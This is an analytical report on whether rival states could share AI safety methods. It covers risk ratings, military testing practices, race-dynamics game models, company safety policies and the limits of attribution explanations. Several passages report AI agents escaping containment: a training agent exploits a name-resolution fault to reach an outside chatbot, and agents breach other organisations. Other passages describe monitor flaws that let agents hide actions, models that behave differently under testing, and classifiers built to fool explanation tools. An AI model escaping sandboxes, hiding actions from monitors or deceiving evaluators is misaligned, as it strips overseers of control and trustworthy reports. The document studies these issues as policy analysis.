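Only the seatbelt argument applies to every form of successful sharing. Anything that makes a rival's AI more reliable, even a good incident reporting scheme, may encourage the rival to use it more. The other dual-use arguments apply to training methods, test materials and research findings, but hardly at all to a warning that a model has escaped its controls.

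The more technical detail rivals share, the higher the risk of leaks. Spying is a particular concern in meetings and joint projects, but a published standard can spread without them. Cheating matters when one side relies on the other's promises or reported results.

The argument about the race would rule out any help to China if taken to its limit. Bessent and McGuire apply it more narrowly, to reject slowing American development or loosening chip controls in return for promises about safety. China is likely to distrust any standard that Washington writes alone or links to those controls. The objection about weak thresholds applies to every standard that declares a system safe enough, even one that a country doesn't share, but not to an agreement only to report incidents or to measure failures in the same way.

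## The case for sharing methods and withholding systems

The objections to helping a rival apply more strongly to some forms of sharing than to others, so rivals could share what carries little risk and keep the rest secret. Two navies with uncrewed boats might agree on a formal version of the collision rules, a program that generates hostile encounters, and a way of counting breaches. Each would keep its controller, sensors and patrol area secret, and perhaps its test results.

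RAND's list of low-detail topics for talks with China rests on similar reasoning, but Bucknall and colleagues develop it more fully and cite two precedents. In the early 1960s, the United States could share basic designs for nuclear locks with the Soviet Union because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. The Open Skies Treaty restricted observation flights to certified sensors of a set resolution, so each country knew beforehand how much a flight could reveal.

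Sharing a method also takes less contact than testing together. American and British government institutes jointly tested an OpenAI model in 2024, which gave each some access to the other's work. Experts from two rival navies would have to meet to write a test procedure, but each navy could then run it with no foreigners aboard.

### Four risks and four kinds of work

Universities and companies already vet their dealings with rival countries. They look into a partner's identity and military links, and consult sanctions and export control lists. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks deal with the peculiarities of a particular technology. For AI safety research they consider four risks:

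- The work may make AI more capable everywhere, including at dangerous tasks, when one country would have preferred to keep the improvement to itself.
- It may help a rival more than it helps the leader, and so narrow the gap between them.
- It may expose other secrets. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks need to know those networks in detail.
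- It may give a partner openings to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They then compare four areas of work. Their "verification mechanisms" are mostly ways to check compliance, such as confirming how much computing power went into training a model, but they also include formal proofs that a system meets its specification. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as companies' safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident, or standards for protecting a model's weights from theft. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations are methods for measuring what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

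| Area of work | Raises capabilities everywhere | Raises a rival's in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance-checking mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

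Protocols are the best candidates for sharing because they mostly record what all the parties already know. The parties learn no new techniques and get no access to each other's AI systems. The main danger is that countries and companies use standards bodies to advance their own interests. Chinese participants pushed favourable standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and then used world trade rules to justify imposing those standards on foreign companies in China. Bucknall and colleagues regard such abuse as the exception.

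Compliance-checking mechanisms come second because confirming a claim reveals less than investigating a system. Checking whether a model was trained on one particular dataset gives only a yes or a no, while investigating what data it was trained on may reveal a great deal. The checker still needs some access to the model and the data, so researchers are working on technical ways to hide both.

Designing the checks still carries some risk. Building them into computer chips may require engineers to disclose how the chips work, and inspectors in a data centre may notice how its owner protects it. A country that helps to design a check could also plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose reducing that danger by developing the checks in public and paying outsiders who find flaws.

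Infrastructure is a worse candidate for sharing because a shared computing cluster can train a dangerous model as easily as it can run a safety experiment. Sharing evaluations is also risky because the techniques testers use to draw out a model's best performance are just as useful to developers who want a better model. For example, researchers found that the instruction "think step by step" greatly improved language models' results on many tasks.

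### How much weight the ratings can bear

Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on argument rather than measurement. They did not survey experts or count leaks from past projects, and they did not define what makes a risk "moderate" rather than "minimal". The paper has more than twenty authors, including specialists in computer science and international relations, so the ratings carry some authority as informed opinion. But no rating in the table is worse than moderate, and the differences between the areas are small.

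The method also favours the two top-rated categories. Protocols get a minimal rating for the risk of exposing secrets, partly because the parties could avoid sensitive subjects. Evaluations get a moderate rating because tests in fields such as biology and hacking involve specialist knowledge, but the parties could avoid those subjects too. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest tests for false or biased content as a safer choice. Evaluations would probably score almost as well as protocols if they got the same allowance. A detailed protocol for testing missile guidance would deserve a worse rating than the table gives protocols. The risk seems to depend more on the subject and level of detail than on the category.

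Protocols that are safe to share may also be less useful, because a protocol that contains only common knowledge cannot teach a rival how to make its systems safer. It could still make testing more likely. A navy may know that it should test its boats in hostile encounters but skip the tests to save time, and a common procedure would give its engineers something to insist on. It would also make two navies' figures comparable. Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each area to future research, so their table shows which work is least risky but not which is most worth doing.

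The ratings also do not resolve RAND's worry that making AI safer encourages riskier use. Bucknall and colleagues mention that safety advances may make a system more suitable for deployment, but they do not consider whether a trusted test procedure would lead a rival to deploy more weapons. Their case for sharing protocols therefore responds well to the fear of leaked techniques but only partly addresses the concern that a rival would become more confident.

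Some specialists would start with evaluations despite the risks. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), one of Bucknall's co-authors, wants the two governments to begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. He thinks they could discuss how to organise a red team, but should not explain how their testers prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge that they feed into models in dual-use fields such as biology. He would have American officials work closely with the leading developers, who can recognise when a harmless-looking detail would reveal something sensitive.

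Sheehan likewise thinks that ways to test for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering new pathogens or escaping human control, would be among the most valuable things to share. He concedes that in some areas, working out how to test for a capability is close to working out how to build it. A tester has to know what a workable pathogen looks like to judge whether a model has designed one. Discussing the make-up of the red team is much safer, but less helpful to a laboratory that lacks expertise in biology.

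Sheehan sees a further benefit in talking about methods. Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but they can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the officials have thought hard about it. A navy that can explain why it tests with two vessels approaching at once has evidently understood something about the collision rules. Its explanation does not prove that it runs the test, and Sheehan does not claim otherwise. He would combine such impressions with an analysis of the other side's interests to predict what it might do.

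### Twenty-two practices for testing military AI

The 22 model practices published by CNAS are the most concrete draft of what rival armed forces might share. American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed them in December 2024, and Russians had joined earlier meetings. A fuller text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), explains each recommendation. Ten of the practices concern design and development, five deployment, and seven standards, incidents and building confidence between states.

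Several of the group's recommendations deal with the realism of tests. Armed forces can rarely collect data on enemy targets, so the group allows them to supplement real data with synthetic data if they record where all of it came from. Test plans should specify how closely a simulation must match reality and how testers will confirm that it does, particularly if an enemy is likely to jam or deceive the system. Trials should include rare and extreme cases and check that the system fails safely.

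The group also wants testing to begin at the design stage, with special care for systems that keep learning in the field. Such a system can drift into untested states, and its learning gives attackers another way to compromise it. The group also wants testers to examine how the parts work together, including new software on older platforms, to check for the kind of communication fault that may have contributed to the US Navy's drone boat accidents.

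The group insists that humans remain responsible for targeting decisions, so tests should also establish whether operators can supervise the system under operational conditions. Results should reach the commanders who will use the system and the civilian leaders above them, and lawyers should be able to tell from the tests whether its use would comply with the laws of war. Red teams should look for unanticipated errors, and planners should identify possible catastrophic ones, especially in strategic command and control.

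The group recommends choosing test methods according to "the extent to which algorithms and components of an AI system are interpretable". Engineers who can read a collision-avoidance planner's list of penalties can concentrate their trials on doubtful cases, but with a neural network they have to rely much more on observing its behaviour. The group considers matching tests to interpretability especially relevant to lethal autonomous weapons and critical decision-support systems. But it does not require either to be interpretable, and it offers no way to measure interpretability or to decide how much extra testing an opaque system needs.

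The practices the group recommends for states come closest to a plan for sharing methods. It says governments should consider publishing their documentation standards and their criteria for deciding how rigorous a test must be and how severe an accident is. They should also consider common standards for investigating "high consequence incidents", including whether foreigners may take part and how to protect classified information. None of this requires a government to publish a model or a test result, and the group makes all publication subject to national security.

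The group left out nearly everything an engineer would need to pass or fail a system. For military systems that include generative AI, it wants errors in weapon control and critical decision support kept within "negligible limits", which developers must specify, but it gives no figure. It does not set a number of trials, a common set of test cases or an acceptable failure rate. Two navies could both follow all 22 practices even if one accepted a failure in every 50 encounters and the other accepted one in 10,000. The group asks governments to consider which practices might go into a binding agreement and what enforcement, if any, would be appropriate, but it proposes no way for one country to find out whether another is following them.

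These gaps probably made agreement easier, because no delegation had to discuss how often its country's weapons fail. They also avoid the danger, which follows from Khlaaf and Myers West's argument, of making a low threshold look respectable. But the practices are too general to be a test standard, so somebody would have to add numbers.

Some numbers would be fairly safe to add. Two navies could agree to run 10,000 encounters from the same generator and to count only those in which the rules impose a duty. These terms describe the test and would reveal nothing about either boat. The sea state required for the trials is more sensitive, because a rival could use it to guess where and when a navy means to operate. The standard could require each navy to test in the worst conditions it expects, without naming them, but then a 95% pass rate in a sheltered bay would look the same as 95% in the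 North Atlantic.

### Benchmarks for national security uses

In *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, Ian Reynolds of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggests that experts from interested countries write shared benchmarks for AI in national security and check that these reflect real circumstances. One benchmark would test models that help leaders with foreign policy decisions for tendencies that could push a crisis towards war. Another would test whether early-warning systems connected with nuclear forces perform as expected and have safeguards against an accidental launch. International lawyers could help assess whether systems comply with the laws of war.

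A foreign policy benchmark might consist of invented crises with a range of possible responses, from a diplomatic protest to an attack. Each country could run its own model on them in private and count how often the model chose force. The scenarios would contain no secrets, but the experts would have to agree on which responses are too aggressive, and governments often disagree about that. One government may regard a naval blockade as a restrained alternative to bombing, while another regards it as an act of war. An early-warning benchmark has clearer answers, because a missile is either there or not. But realistic sensor data are among armed forces' most closely guarded secrets, and a system that does well on artificial data may still fail on real data.

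Reynolds recognises that governments may conceal poor results, or decline to take part to avoid revealing what their systems can do. He hopes that repeated dealings and well-chosen incentives will persuade them to join. Private benchmark results cannot reassure the other side, but they would still have some use, since a general who learns that his own system recommends force too readily has good reason to fix it.

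Benchmarks also change what developers work on. Bucknall and colleagues note that a difficult test becomes a target, which they think could be useful if the test measures safety. That depends on developers improving the system rather than the score. If the crisis scenarios are included in a model's training data, the model may respond to them with restraint but behave differently in a new crisis.

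CSIS presents the scheme partly as a way for the United States to lead on international norms, in line with the Trump administration's aim of countering Chinese influence in standards bodies. That may help the scheme win support in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to refuse. A benchmark cannot make the two sides' results comparable if only one side uses it.

### Small exchanges to begin with

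At a Brookings event in October 2026, several specialists looked for first steps that would reveal very little. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control for now. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control negotiations need.

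Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on two problems that developers in both countries face. The first is how to test for loss of control, including how to build a sandbox, a closed environment that a model cannot escape. The second is how to test models that may behave differently once they recognise a test. Both look like good candidates for sharing, because a better sandbox restrains a model without making it more capable, and a model that behaves well only during tests would undermine every other shared test.

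Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings' China centre, proposed "selective sharing" of information about incidents. Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents weeks earlier, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Chan suggested the two governments could begin with a few incidents of concern, including ones already in the news, and build from there, rather than first negotiating detailed rules on what each side must disclose. For instance, they could use OpenAI's published account of the Australian breaches to work out what a useful warning should contain and how soon it should arrive, without either side disclosing anything new.

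Chan had set out a broader programme before the May summit, in the interview *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan). He called for common but non-binding safety guidelines for frontier models, with shared definitions of high-risk uses and restrictions on help with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. He wanted to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which criminals or terrorists look for the least restrictive model in either country. If only American developers tighten their safeguards, attackers can switch to a Chinese model and use it against American targets. Both countries therefore gain when both tighten their safeguards, whatever they think of each other, although they gain less if a capable model from elsewhere has weaker ones.

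He would also have the two countries share limited information about attempted misuse, including examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour and the types of attacker involved. This may go further than Singer would accept. A prompt that got past one company's safeguards may well work on another's models, and a government that receives it as a warning could also use it. A general description of the attack would be safer to share, but less useful to the other side's engineers in blocking it.

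## Whether competition weakens safety practice

Two navies could agree on a good test procedure and still not use it, because testing takes time and each may fear that the other will skip it and get its boats to sea first. Imbrie and Kania worry about this kind of haste, and many supporters of common standards assume it happens. But it is disputed whether rivals cut safety work because of each other, and whether a common standard would stop them.

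### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition could weaken safety precautions. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

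A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The model assumes that teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In one case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n equally cautious teams reduces its level of precautions, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Precautions therefore fall with more teams or more enmity and rise with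 a larger μ, because capability then counts for more and a team gains less by reducing precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
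| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because it shows teams when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. Lowering enmity (e) to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20% when there are five teams that know nothing about capabilities. Extra teams nearly always raise the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. The winner of a large field is then probably capable enough to win without dropping precautions.

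In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. Two navies that exchange benchmark scores could add to it, because they learn how close their race is. The teams in the model never learn how careful their rivals are, and they cannot make binding promises, although the paper suggests agreements as a way out. The model therefore gives some support to sharing test methods while withholding results. Two navies could confirm that each other's boats were tested without publishing how well the boats did.

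The model cannot show that real developers behave this way, because it assumes that precautions slow a team down and that one winner takes everything. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents another model, in which the race runs over many rounds and safe developers pay a cost and move more slowly, but only those who ignore safety bear the risk. Each developer would then have a stronger reason to be careful than when others share the damage, as Australia did when OpenAI's model broke into its Medicare statistics service.

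### When assurance is enough

A smaller game, with invented numbers, shows what a standard would have to do. Suppose two countries compete for a prize worth 100, such as the export market for uncrewed boats. If both test fully, or both cut their tests, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one cuts its tests, it has a 70% chance. The winner's boats have a 5% chance of failing badly if it tested them fully and a 20% chance if it cut its tests. If they fail badly, each country loses L, for instance because the failure starts a naval clash.

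When only one country cuts its tests, the chance of a failure is 70% of 20% plus 30% of 5%, or 15.5%. If L is 100, the country that cut can expect 70 − 15.5 = 54.5, and the one that tested can expect 30 − 15.5 = 14.5. The other results follow in the same way:

| | L = 100 | L = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 45 each | 35 each |
| One cuts its tests | 54.5 for the one that cuts, 14.5 for the other | 23.5 for the one that cuts, −16.5 for the other |
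| Both cut their tests | 30 each | −10 each |

At L = 100, each country does better by cutting its tests, whatever the other does. It gets 54.5 instead of 45 if its rival tests, and 30 instead of 14.5 if its rival does not. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries cut their tests and get 30, although each would have got 45 if both had tested.

At L = 300, a country that expects its rival to test does better by testing too, with a payoff of 35 rather than 23.5. If it expects the rival to cut, it does better by cutting too, losing 10 rather than 16.5. Each country will therefore test if it is sure enough that the other will. The better choice depends on the rival in this way when L is between about 190 and 444. Below that range, cutting is better whatever the rival does, and above it, testing is better.

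A country doesn't need to be certain that its rival will test before it tests too. At L = 300, it should test if it thinks there is at least a 36% chance that its rival will, but at L = 200 it needs to be about 92% sure. Even a voluntary standard with some evidence behind it could be enough at L = 300, while L = 200 would require very convincing evidence.

At L = 100, assurance that a rival has tested does not give a country a reason to test, because it would still gain 9.5 by cutting its own testing. A standard would have to impose an expected penalty of more than 15.5 to make testing the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty itself has to exceed 31. Enforcing it requires compliance checks and someone able to punish violations, which are the parts of an agreement that rivals find hardest to accept.

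Quicker tests could have the same effect. Suppose the two countries share a program that generates hostile encounters, and it shortens testing so much that cutting raises a country's chance of winning to only 55%. At L = 100, a country gets 45 by testing and 41.75 by cutting if its rival tests. If its rival cuts, it gets 31.75 by testing and 30 by cutting. Both countries would therefore test without any promise or penalty. Sharing methods might help most by making tests quicker.

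The countries' beliefs matter as much as the true costs. If a serious accident convinces both that untested boats fail half the time, the game at L = 100 becomes one where assurance is enough. A smaller prize has the same effect as a larger L. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform a broad range of intellectual tasks. It sets out the prisoner's dilemma as supporters of racing see it, then objects that they may overestimate the benefits of racing, which also makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

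A company, however, counts only the part of L that it expects to bear itself, through lost customers, lawsuits or fines. When much of the harm falls on outsiders, it may therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even if the total damage would be far above 444.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits the theory best. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Such promises were fairly common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features that company policies share.

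Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company attributed this to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. These statements sound like those of a player in the assurance game who would hold back if others did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

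Competition may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic (2026) said the new version came from more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The old rule had a single trigger, and Semafor reports that the company wanted more flexible responses, so it might have replaced the rule even without rivals. Blaming competitors is also a convenient way to explain an unpopular decision. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that explaining the change by competition oversimplifies but "doesn't seem wrong", and that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word.

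Competition seems to have led Anthropic to weaken its safety commitments, but that does not show that the company tested its next models less. Its new policy provides for risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside reviewers.

### OpenAI slows down alone

In August, by contrast, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold, after its agents breached Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also acted because of early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, even if the company never releases it.

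OpenAI reported that the changes brought "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In the game at L = 100, no player would accept such a delay while its rival carried on.

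On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training used a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

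OpenAI also began to formalise its decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, says the company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires the model to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

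OpenAI had reasons for all this that had little to do with a general concern for safety. Its containment had failed publicly, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Another breach could have brought lawsuits and new restrictions. Some of its safety work also has a legal basis. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how company practice fits California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice.

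The company was also short of computing power. The journalist Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that it stopped new sign-ups for its $200 subscription because of demand for Astra, while former researchers issued warnings and employees resigned. Such a company may lose less from a pause in training than it seems, if it can use some of the idle computers to serve customers.

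A company can spend heavily on safety and still overestimate how well its safeguards work. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not confirmed the fixes, according to BNN Bloomberg.

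### A call for common limits

OpenAI's leaders evidently do not want to keep slowing down alone. In September, chief executive Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui notes that consensus may be difficult. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* also expresses doubt that all the frontier developers will agree on a pace.

In November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But they propose neither an inspector nor a penalty for companies that do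 not comply. Their plan could work if each company mainly needs reassurance that the others will comply, but it would fail in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company gains by breaking the rules whatever the others do. The plan could also benefit OpenAI by restraining any rival that was catching up.

The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new transformative abilities once the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies' scores are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's models split text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 70, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into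 120, their scores are 0.70 and 0.58. The second model would seem to have passed the limit only because it splits the text into more tokens.

Publishing a score of this kind would also show every company how close its rivals were. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge raises the risk, which is a reason to pair any such score with evidence about precautions.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that competition also has benefits, because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Competition could also improve safety directly if customers avoided companies whose agents broke into other people's computers, a possibility the race model leaves out.

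### Moonshot removes hacking data

The Chinese developer Moonshot also gave up some capability in October. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it. *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that the model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a version without the cuts scored 90.5%. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls the company's description of the reduction frank and unusual for a product launch.

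Moonshot sacrificed only a modest amount of hacking ability. The previous model had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so the score rose by 48 percentage points when it could have risen by 57.5. Moonshot also says the model kept its general programming skills, which most customers probably care about more, so the restraint cost the company relatively little in sales.

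Moonshot may also have been responding to its government. A week earlier, China had proposed banning the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software and restricting tools that find software flaws automatically. A company about to publish a capable model worldwide had good reason to remove such material first. InternetUA mentions the proposal but does not say it caused the decision.

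Written commitments in China are harder to interpret. A research laboratory and a safety organisation wrote the Shanghai framework on extreme risks. A similar commitment from Alibaba or DeepSeek would be better evidence of how commercial pressure affects safety practice, particularly if the company kept it even when a competitor released a model first.

Rivalry between governments has had a more visible effect. It led President Trump to postpone his order on early access to frontier models and may have weakened the order, but did not stop it.

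### What evidence would decide the question

These cases are few, and the companies supplied most of the facts. They suggest that competition affects some decisions, especially promises to stop, and that a serious accident or a change in the law can outweigh it. They do not show how often developers shorten tests because a rival is close.

Testing records would be the most useful evidence of whether competition weakens safety practice. For each frontier model, a developer could publish the number of days between the end of training and release, the hours that red teams spent on it, and the computing power used for monitoring. If these figures regularly fell just after a competitor's release, and not at other times, competition would be the likely cause. Researchers would also need to know how many serious faults were found after release, because shorter testing may simply be more efficient.

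It is a separate question whether assurance that rivals are also testing is enough to keep developers testing. OpenAI's August pause offers one observation. Anthropic did not follow, but it may have believed that its own safeguards were already adequate. A voluntary standard with outside auditors would provide better evidence, especially if some companies joined and others did not. If members kept testing while they could see that the others were too, reassurance would be working. If they left one by one even though audits showed that everyone was complying, that would point to a prisoner's dilemma and the need for penalties. Members that kept testing while outsiders overtook them would presumably have tested without a standard.

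Researchers could also compare how developers test models covered by California's or the European Union's rules with how the same developers test models those rules don't cover. Much more thorough testing of the covered models would suggest that companies do the extra work only because every competitor has to do it too, or because they fear fines.

Armed forces publish much less, so the best evidence may come from accident investigations. After the US Navy's drone boats collided off California, for example, investigators could have asked whether anyone had shortened or waived a test to meet a deadline, and whether that deadline had been set because of competition with China.

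## What explanations of an AI system can establish

After a collision between two navies' uncrewed boats, investigators on both sides will ask why one boat turned. A common standard could require the navies to answer, but the answer has to be both usable and true. Readers can judge whether they understand an explanation, but they cannot tell whether it is true just by reading it, because a false explanation may be equally clear.

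From 2017 to 2021, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran an explainable AI programme that focused largely on making explanations usable. It paid teams to build learned systems that people could understand, without much loss of accuracy. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed the results in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program*. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of reading an explanation could make users do worse. The ship's officers who tried Jose and colleagues' collision planner had a similar experience. In the DARPA programme, explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, which is also when investigators would want them.

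Unlike the collision planner, a neural network has no list of named penalties behind its choices. To explain a choice, developers can score each input's influence on it, study the network's internal activity, or read the text that many models write before they answer.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

An attribution method divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Suppose a ship's warning system estimates the probability that an approaching boat is about to attack. The estimate is 0.1 with no information about the boat, 0.5 with only its speed, 0.3 with only its heading, and 0.9 with both. Speed raises the estimate by 0.4 if it is added first and by 0.6 if it is added after heading, so its average credit is 0.5. Heading raises the estimate by 0.2 if it is added first and by 0.4 if it is added after speed, so its average credit is 0.3.

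These credits are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. With n inputs, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when the system has only those inputs. The factorials give the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, that share is always one half. The credits add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists this property among four that no other attribution method combines.

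The formula does not specify v, so a common standard would have to. Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP, the best-known attribution tool, fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the outputs. An engineer could draw the missing heading from all boats or only from boats travelling at the same speed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) warns that such choices substantially affect the scores. It also notes that an exact calculation needs every combination of inputs, over a million for 20 inputs, so tools usually estimate the scores.

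The scores also depend on the choice of background data. If the data come from a strait full of speedboats, the system's average estimate is already high, and a boat's speed adds little to it. With data from a fishing ground, speed would get a higher score for the same network. A rival could reproduce a navy's scores only with the navy's background data, which would help to show where the navy patrols.

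Even an exact calculation can mislead. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two inputs:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row, where both inputs are 1. While input 1 stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of input 2. The average output is 0.75 over all four rows, 1 over the rows where input 1 is 1, and 1.25 over the rows where input 2 is 1. Input 1 therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, which averages to a credit of zero. Input 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its credit is 0.25. SHAP thus gives no credit to the input that determines the output in this case, and some credit to an input that doesn't affect it.

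The arithmetic is correct, but the scores describe why this output differs from the average, and an investigator usually wants to know what would have changed the output. Létoffé and colleagues propose basing the credit on which inputs are enough to guarantee the output. Input 1 would then receive all the credit.

### Explanations of random networks

Some explanations of a model depend very little on the model itself. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly most influenced a network's output. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that many aspects of the maps stayed the same when the researchers randomised the network and the labels on its training data. If a map looks equally sensible for a network that has learned nothing, it cannot show what the trained network learned. Some of the saliency methods passed the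 test.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that developers could also deliberately deceive attribution tools. LIME and SHAP alter a system's inputs and record how the output changes, but many of the altered cases are combinations that would never occur in reality. The researchers built a classifier that judged defendants' risk of reoffending by race alone. They added a second component that recognised the artificial cases and sent them to a harmless model, so the tools mostly attributed the classifier's decisions to harmless inputs. This is a serious weakness between rivals, because a government with something to hide has a motive to use the same method.

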